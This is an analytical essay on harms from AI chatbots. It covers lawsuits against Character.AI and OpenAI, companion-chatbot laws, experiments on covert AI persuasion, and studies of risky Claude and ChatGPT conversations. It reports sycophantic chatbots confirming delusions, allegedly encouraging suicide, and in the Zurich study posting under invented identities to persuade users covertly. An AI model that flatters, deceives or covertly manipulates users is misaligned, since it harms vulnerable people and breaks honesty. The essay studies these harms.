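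Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the chatbot's output was speech which users had a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared chatbots to video games and social media, but they needed to show that chatbots share the features for which those media are protected, such as expressing somebody's ideas. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the companies free to raise the argument again.

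On the other question she divided the case in two. The app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not as far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. She drew on a Florida case about a driver whom the Lyft app had allegedly distracted, where the fault lay in the app and not in any idea it conveyed. The alleged defects in Character.AI included:

- no check of users' ages
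- no way to report a problem
- no way for users to exclude indecent content
- characters with human mannerisms

In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The line between content and design is hard to draw for a chatbot. On a social network, users write the posts and the company designs the feed. A chatbot's developer is responsible for both the content and the design, and much of the design is how the model writes. For example, the human mannerisms that Garcia complained of included stuttering and typing "Uhm", which are part of the chatbot's text.

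One rough test for separating faults in a chatbot's design from its speech is whether someone can describe the fault without quoting a particular reply. By this test, a missing age check is a design fault, while "please do my sweet king" is speech. Sycophancy falls in between because it appears only in words but is a tendency that training produces across millions of conversations, and developers can measure and reduce it. If courts treat such tendencies as part of the design, a company could be liable for harm through text much as it would be for harm from a faulty heater. If courts treat them as speech, a chat-only system's text, which is its only means of affecting the world, would have nearly the same protection as a novel.

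Causation is also a problem for design claims, because the plaintiff must show that a better design would have prevented the harm. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so a check that enforced this limit would have admitted a 14-year-old boy, though it might have given him a more restricted version. Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms, which depends most on the chatbot's words, is closer to the alleged cause, because she argued that her son did not understand that the character was not real.

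*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the judge's ruling gave the First Amendment only a cursory analysis, although the amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, perhaps with false hopes of winning. In June 2025 the company asked permission to appeal immediately, arguing that the order could affect millions of people's access to information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The settlement left the First Amendment question open. It has since arisen in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting, where the widow of one victim argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's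 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### What the states allege

Private plaintiffs have continued to file suits, though their claims are only allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

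On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The unsafe behavior they allege includes encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it.

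States that sue a company for misleading consumers avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. They generally have to show that the company made a misleading claim about its product, and can often do so without proving that any conversation caused a death. A victory for the states might therefore establish little about how the text affected its readers. No court had ruled on any of these suits when Moen checked in late October.

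Kentucky has filed a similar lawsuit against Character Technologies and its founders, set out in the Attorney General's *Complaint*. Because the company is in bankruptcy, a win for the state might change little about its conduct, but the ruling could still matter to whoever buys the models.

### Rules for companion chatbots

The best-known law on companion chatbots is California's Senate Bill 243, which passed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Its main provisions apply at different points between the chatbot writing something and the user acting on it.

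| What the company must do | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm | The text |
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could think it human | What the reader believes |
| Remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Long use and attachment |
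| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Between feeling and action |

People who can show that a violation injured them can also sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California law from the same month bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute that the AI caused the harm at all.

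New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind all users, adults as well as minors, every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general enforces the law.

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI probably helps least, because a label had little effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It could help more with a child who believes that a character is a real person, as Garcia alleged her son did. The three-hour reminder also doesn't reach anyone who talks for an hour every night, as a dependent user might for months.

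Character.AI went further than either law in 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such a ban prevents these conversations from starting, so nobody has to judge which sentences are dangerous. But it depends on the company finding out which users are under 18, and a teenager who loses one companion can open a general-purpose chatbot instead.

The duty to refer users to crisis services is the most direct response to the deaths, but Raine shows that referrals may do little to protect a user. By OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT gave the boy such advice more than 100 times before he died. A chatbot could make every referral the law requires and still, between referrals, remain the only listener with whom a person discusses dying. To prevent that, a company would have to change the rest of the conversation or bring in someone who can do more than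 write.

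## From single conversations to effects on a population

A court considering one death reads one person's transcripts. Measuring how chatbots affect a whole country requires adding up their effects across millions of conversations, most of them harmless. The total depends on how many people an influence reaches and how strongly it affects each of them.

A rough way to do the sum is to multiply four numbers:

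total effect = *N* × *s* × *d* × *t*.

Here *N* is the number of people who use the chatbot, *s* is the share of them who encounter the influence, *d* is its average effect on those people, and *t* is how long the effect lasts. If *d* is in points on a 0–100 opinion scale and *t* is in weeks, the total is in point-weeks. A person whose opinion shifts by 10 points for three weeks adds 30 point-weeks.

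The table works through two invented cases.

| | Chatbot that argues openly for a campaign | Everyday assistant with a slight slant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share exposed | 1% | 60% |
| Average effect on those exposed | 12 points | 0.1 points |
| Duration | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Total effect | 600,000 point-weeks | 600,000 point-weeks |

The totals are equal, but researchers could detect the 12-point change much more easily. They would need only a few hundred participants, compared with hundreds of thousands for a change of a tenth of a point.

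Two shifts with the same total effect can also do different amounts of damage. A 12-point shift may change what someone does, while a shift of a tenth of a point matters only to people who were already close to changing their minds. The formula treats each person separately, so it also leaves out what happens when many people act on the same advice at once.

Researchers measure how long persuasion lasts less often than they measure its immediate effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political persuasion, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, about 1% of the effect would remain after five months. In the later contest between AI systems and expert humans, about 15% remained after five to ten months. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits a pattern in which most of the change fades quickly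 and a small part stays. Some effects fade less. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of weak influence over a long period is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue covertly against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

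Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is very hard to tell from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085, though adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow it. The true effect of the covert chatbot could therefore be zero, or two or three times the estimate. Either way, it is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

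Two very different explanations could account for such a small average, and the averages alone can't show which is right. Perhaps the topic came up for nearly everyone and covert argument was about a tenth as effective as open argument. That would mean people resist or overlook an argument they didn't ask for. Or perhaps covert argument worked just as well when it happened, but the topic came up for only about 9% of the participants (9% of 0.36 is roughly 0.03). In that case, people would be easy to influence on any subject they often discuss, and the experiment happened to use one they rarely do.

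Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for politics, but people constantly bring other subjects to chatbots. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests, more than any other use. A chatbot's bad habits in giving advice could therefore affect far more conversations than a covert opinion about economic policy could.

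### The difficulty of getting people to listen

Political campaigns can bring up a topic themselves, but they then have to find people willing to talk about it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments with paid participants measure only acceptance, because the participants are paid to receive the message.

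The AI's advantage looks much smaller, though still useful, once the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites the team's estimate that a chatbot costs $48–75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign with a million dollars would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people with chatbots and 10,000 without them.

Tadepalli finds very little AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One of them reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, between 17 and 34 stayed that long.

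Suppose the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied each moved by 13 points, about as far as participants did when Hackenburg and colleagues set AI systems against champion debaters. The average shift among all targeted voters would then be 0.2 points. That is probably too high, because many of the people who answer a campaign's texts are likely to support it already.

Voters may also dislike being approached this way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a human campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. People judged outreach more negatively when it aimed to persuade, and also when it came from an AI.

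Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But this evidence concerns advertisements, not conversations, and polls taken during a campaign would already include most of the people its advertisements had persuaded. Polls also miss by several points for many reasons, so a real effect of a few tenths of a point could be impossible to see in election results.

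His argument is stronger for foreign influence operations, whose operators have strong motives and few scruples. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, so none had gained a real audience. Many of the operators got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

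Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He defines persuasion broadly, to include skills like building relationships and getting attention, and guesses that current AI systems are better at it than an average person but worse than an average professional.

All three writers are mainly describing persuaders who have to find an audience. A popular chatbot already has one, although the covert experiment indicates that people can use a chatbot for eight weeks without giving it much chance to influence them on a particular issue. Some voters raise politics themselves. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that before the midterms, chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. A chatbot already has the attention of someone who asks it whom to vote for, but its recommendation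 isn't evidence that anyone followed it.

### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

Chatbots have covertly persuaded people outside the laboratory at least once. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes the study's aims and calls it a large-scale field experiment. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

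According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors had compared GPT-4o's written arguments with ones from the forum and placed it much lower, at about the 78th percentile.

Part of the gap may come from lying. The accounts used invented identities, including that of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a made-up personal experience can persuade people when evidence would not. Linch considers the study unethical and its contest with human users unfair, but thinks the unfairness makes it a better guide to malicious persuasion, which would also be unfair.

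The experiment does little to answer the argument about attention, because the forum supplied that attention. Everyone who posts there has asked for objections and agreed to consider them. In that respect, the forum is even more favourable to persuasion than a paid experiment. In the formula, the accounts had a large *d* and a tiny *s*.

It does count against another part of Tadepalli's case. He asks whether anyone has seen AI persuasion working online, and describes bot accounts that seem to convince nobody. But the bots people notice are the clumsy ones. A reader whose mind had been changed by one of the Zurich accounts would have remembered a good conversation with a stranger, so successful covert persuasion would go unnoticed whether it was common or rare.

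### How often Claude conversations go badly

Political persuasion by chatbots seems to have a small average effect. Other harms are concentrated in a few conversations, so an average over all users would hide them.

The largest study of such conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A small model first discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, as well as those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

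- The chatbot might distort the user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe.
- The user might hand over moral judgements. Asking for the chatbot's opinion now and then was mild, while trusting only its ethical guidance was severe.
- The user might hand over decisions and actions. At the severe level, the user did this with many decisions in several parts of life.

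The model also rated four conditions that might make these risks worse, such as attachment to the chatbot and personal vulnerability.

Severe risk of a distorted picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a person who uses a chatbot mainly for personal troubles. If the rate were the same for everybody, someone who discussed a relationship with it once a week would have about four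 conversations a year with at least a moderate risk.

In most of the conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, the chatbot either agreed with a falsehood, rather than inventing one, or expressed confidence about something nobody could know, such as what another person secretly felt. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the belief grew as the conversation continued.

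The researchers found signs that users had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which would be about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some of these users acted on the belief by filing documents, ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most went on believing, unlike the users who sent messages the chatbot had written and then regretted it. As with the regretted messages, the true number is probably higher, partly because the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation.

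The rates of severe cases are less certain than their decimal places make them look. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with those of human raters, over 95% were within one level of each other. But on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors would change the rate considerably. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The data also cover only Claude, whose users and habits differ from those of other chatbots.

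### A rising rate with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Part of the increase came from users talking more about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months, and new models alone would probably have caused a sudden jump.

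The people who rate conversations may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 ratings include 50 of risky conversations and hundreds of complaints about ordinary mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and 400 of the complaints disappear, the share of risky conversations rises from 5% to 8.3% (50 of 600), although their number hasn't changed. Users may also have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer but fell again towards the end of the year.

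### From a rate to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed certain signs in a given week. Multiplying that share by the number of weekly users, which was more than 800 million at the time, gives an estimate of how many people showed those signs.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
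|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

News coverage repeated these counts, as in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The year-old rates behind them are a poor basis for a new count, because OpenAI warned that the rates could change materially as its methods and users changed. If the rates had held, the counts would be somewhat larger now, since ChatGPT had over a billion users by August 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026).

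The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several of these signs. The weekly counts can't be added either, because many of the people counted in one week will be counted again in the next.

Some of those people won't be in crisis. OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else. It would flag 0.07% of users, the same rate OpenAI reported. Three in seven of those users would be flagged wrongly, and the software would miss a fifth of the real cases.

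A count of people in crisis doesn't measure how many people chatbots harm. As OpenAI points out, any very large group of users will include people in distress, and many of them would be in distress even if chatbots did not exist. Suppose ChatGPT's replies made things worse for one in every 1,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, and better for five in every 1,000. ChatGPT would then harm 1,200 people a week and help 6,000. If the proportions were reversed, it would harm 6,000 and help 1,200, but OpenAI's software would still count 1.2 million people.

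The figure for attachment comes a little closer to measuring an effect of the chatbot, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But some of those users were lonely beforehand, and attachment may have relieved their loneliness.

To estimate harm from these counts, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different replies. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by measuring how often replies were bad. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65–80%, depending on the subject. But OpenAI gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so the number of poor replies that remain is unknown. The standards are also debatable, since clinicians who judged individual replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

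The counts do show how many people a change in the way a chatbot handles a crisis would affect. If a therapist with 50 clients used a reply that makes one person in 10,000 worse off, they could work for a lifetime without harming anyone with it. A chatbot that gave the same reply to 1.2 million people each week would harm 120 of them.

### One model in millions of conversations

Human advisers also make mistakes, but there are many different advisers, whereas millions of people consult the same popular chatbot.

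If a million people each ask a different human adviser the same question, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people will get bad advice. The number will very rarely be below 9,700 or above 10,300. If they all ask one model instead, and it also has a 1% chance of being wrong but gives everybody the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all one million do. The expected number is 10,000 in both cases, so the exposure calculation doesn't show this difference.

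Real chatbots fall between these extremes, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and partly at random. But even a slight tendency to err together matters in a large population. Write σ for the typical size of an error in one person's advice, *c* for the correlation between the errors of any two people's advice, and *n* for the number of people. The typical size of the average error is

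σ √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*).

If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors are uncorrelated, the average error across a million people has a standard deviation of σ/1000, because the errors mostly cancel. If the correlation between any two people's errors is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is about σ/10, a hundred times larger, and adding more people hardly reduces it.

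Household spending is a case where giving many people the same advice could matter, even if the advice is sensible. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They randomly varied who received information about past inflation and who talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving. People mostly asked about their own budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their understanding of economics.

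Cutting back may be good advice for one family with a tight budget. But if tens of millions of families cut back in the same month, shops sell less and some lay off staff, whose families then have to cut back too. The trial makes only the first step plausible, that people get mostly similar advice and partly follow it. It did not measure the wider effect, which 4,000 people are too few to cause.

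Chatbots' political slants could also be correlated. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the phrase "manufactured consensus" for the worry that chatbots' built-in biases and excessive agreement will shape opinions without users noticing. It notes that most larger models lean slightly left on average. If so, switching to another company's chatbot would only partly remove the bias. The paper proposes offering people a variety of chatbot personas, but acknowledges that researchers know little about whether this would help.

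The chatbot in the covert experiment argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If a company used such a chatbot on a whole country, much of the effect on average opinion would cancel out. A covert chatbot that pushed everyone the same way could move the average by about 1 percentage point, enough to decide a close vote.

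Sycophancy has the reverse pattern. The same fault in every conversation pushes each user further towards their own opinion. Two people who have quarrelled could each ask ChatGPT about it and come away more certain of being right. Average opinion would not move, so a survey that tracked only the average would miss the effect.

An update can introduce a fault into every conversation at nearly the same time. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, people all over the world began to get worse advice in the same week. Human therapists and financial advisers could not change their habits that quickly. OpenAI could also withdraw the update for everybody within about a day, and its later changes to how ChatGPT handles crises reached all users of the new model, whereas retraining thousands of human counsellors would take years.

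A fault that appears only when a user is suicidal or deluded would be as widely shared as the flattery was. It would be harder to notice, because the people who encounter it are usually alone and often in no condition to recognise it.

### Applying the definition of low stakes

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, and if developers can notice a problem and retrain the system before the damage accumulates.

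Covert political persuasion by an everyday chatbot fits the first part well, because a single conversation has almost no effect, eight weeks of them have very little, and most of the change would probably fade. It fits the second part less well. Velez and colleagues needed 3,160 people and eight weeks to measure an effect that small, even though they knew what to look for. A company unaware of its model's slant could leave it in place for years, so the effect would never have time to fade.

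A single reply to a suicidal person can matter enormously. Nearly all such replies do no lasting damage, so the size of the problem depends on how rare the exceptions are and how quickly someone finds them. At 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' rate implies that about 76,000 carry a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. If a developer took a month to find and correct the cause, about 2.3 million such conversations would take place in the meantime. If one in 100,000 of those led to an irreversible harm that a better reply would have prevented, 23 people would be harmed. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of it, but the calculation shows how a fault can barely change a developer's averages and still lead to deaths.

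People's exposure to chatbots is also growing, regardless of the rate of bad replies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. If a developer halved its rate of bad replies while the number of conversations doubled, the number of bad replies would stay the same.

Developers don't yet seem to notice these failures reliably. Users' ratings are a poor way to find them, because users tend to approve of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. Human review doesn't make up for this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that had to search millions of messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. Automatic alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian,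 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's system for warning parents about suicidal teenagers had failed to warn them.

Noticing a problem is not always enough to know how to respond to it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed half a million conversations and saw the rate of risky ones rise through 2025. They could not determine whether the model, its users or the sample had changed, and each of those would call for a different response.
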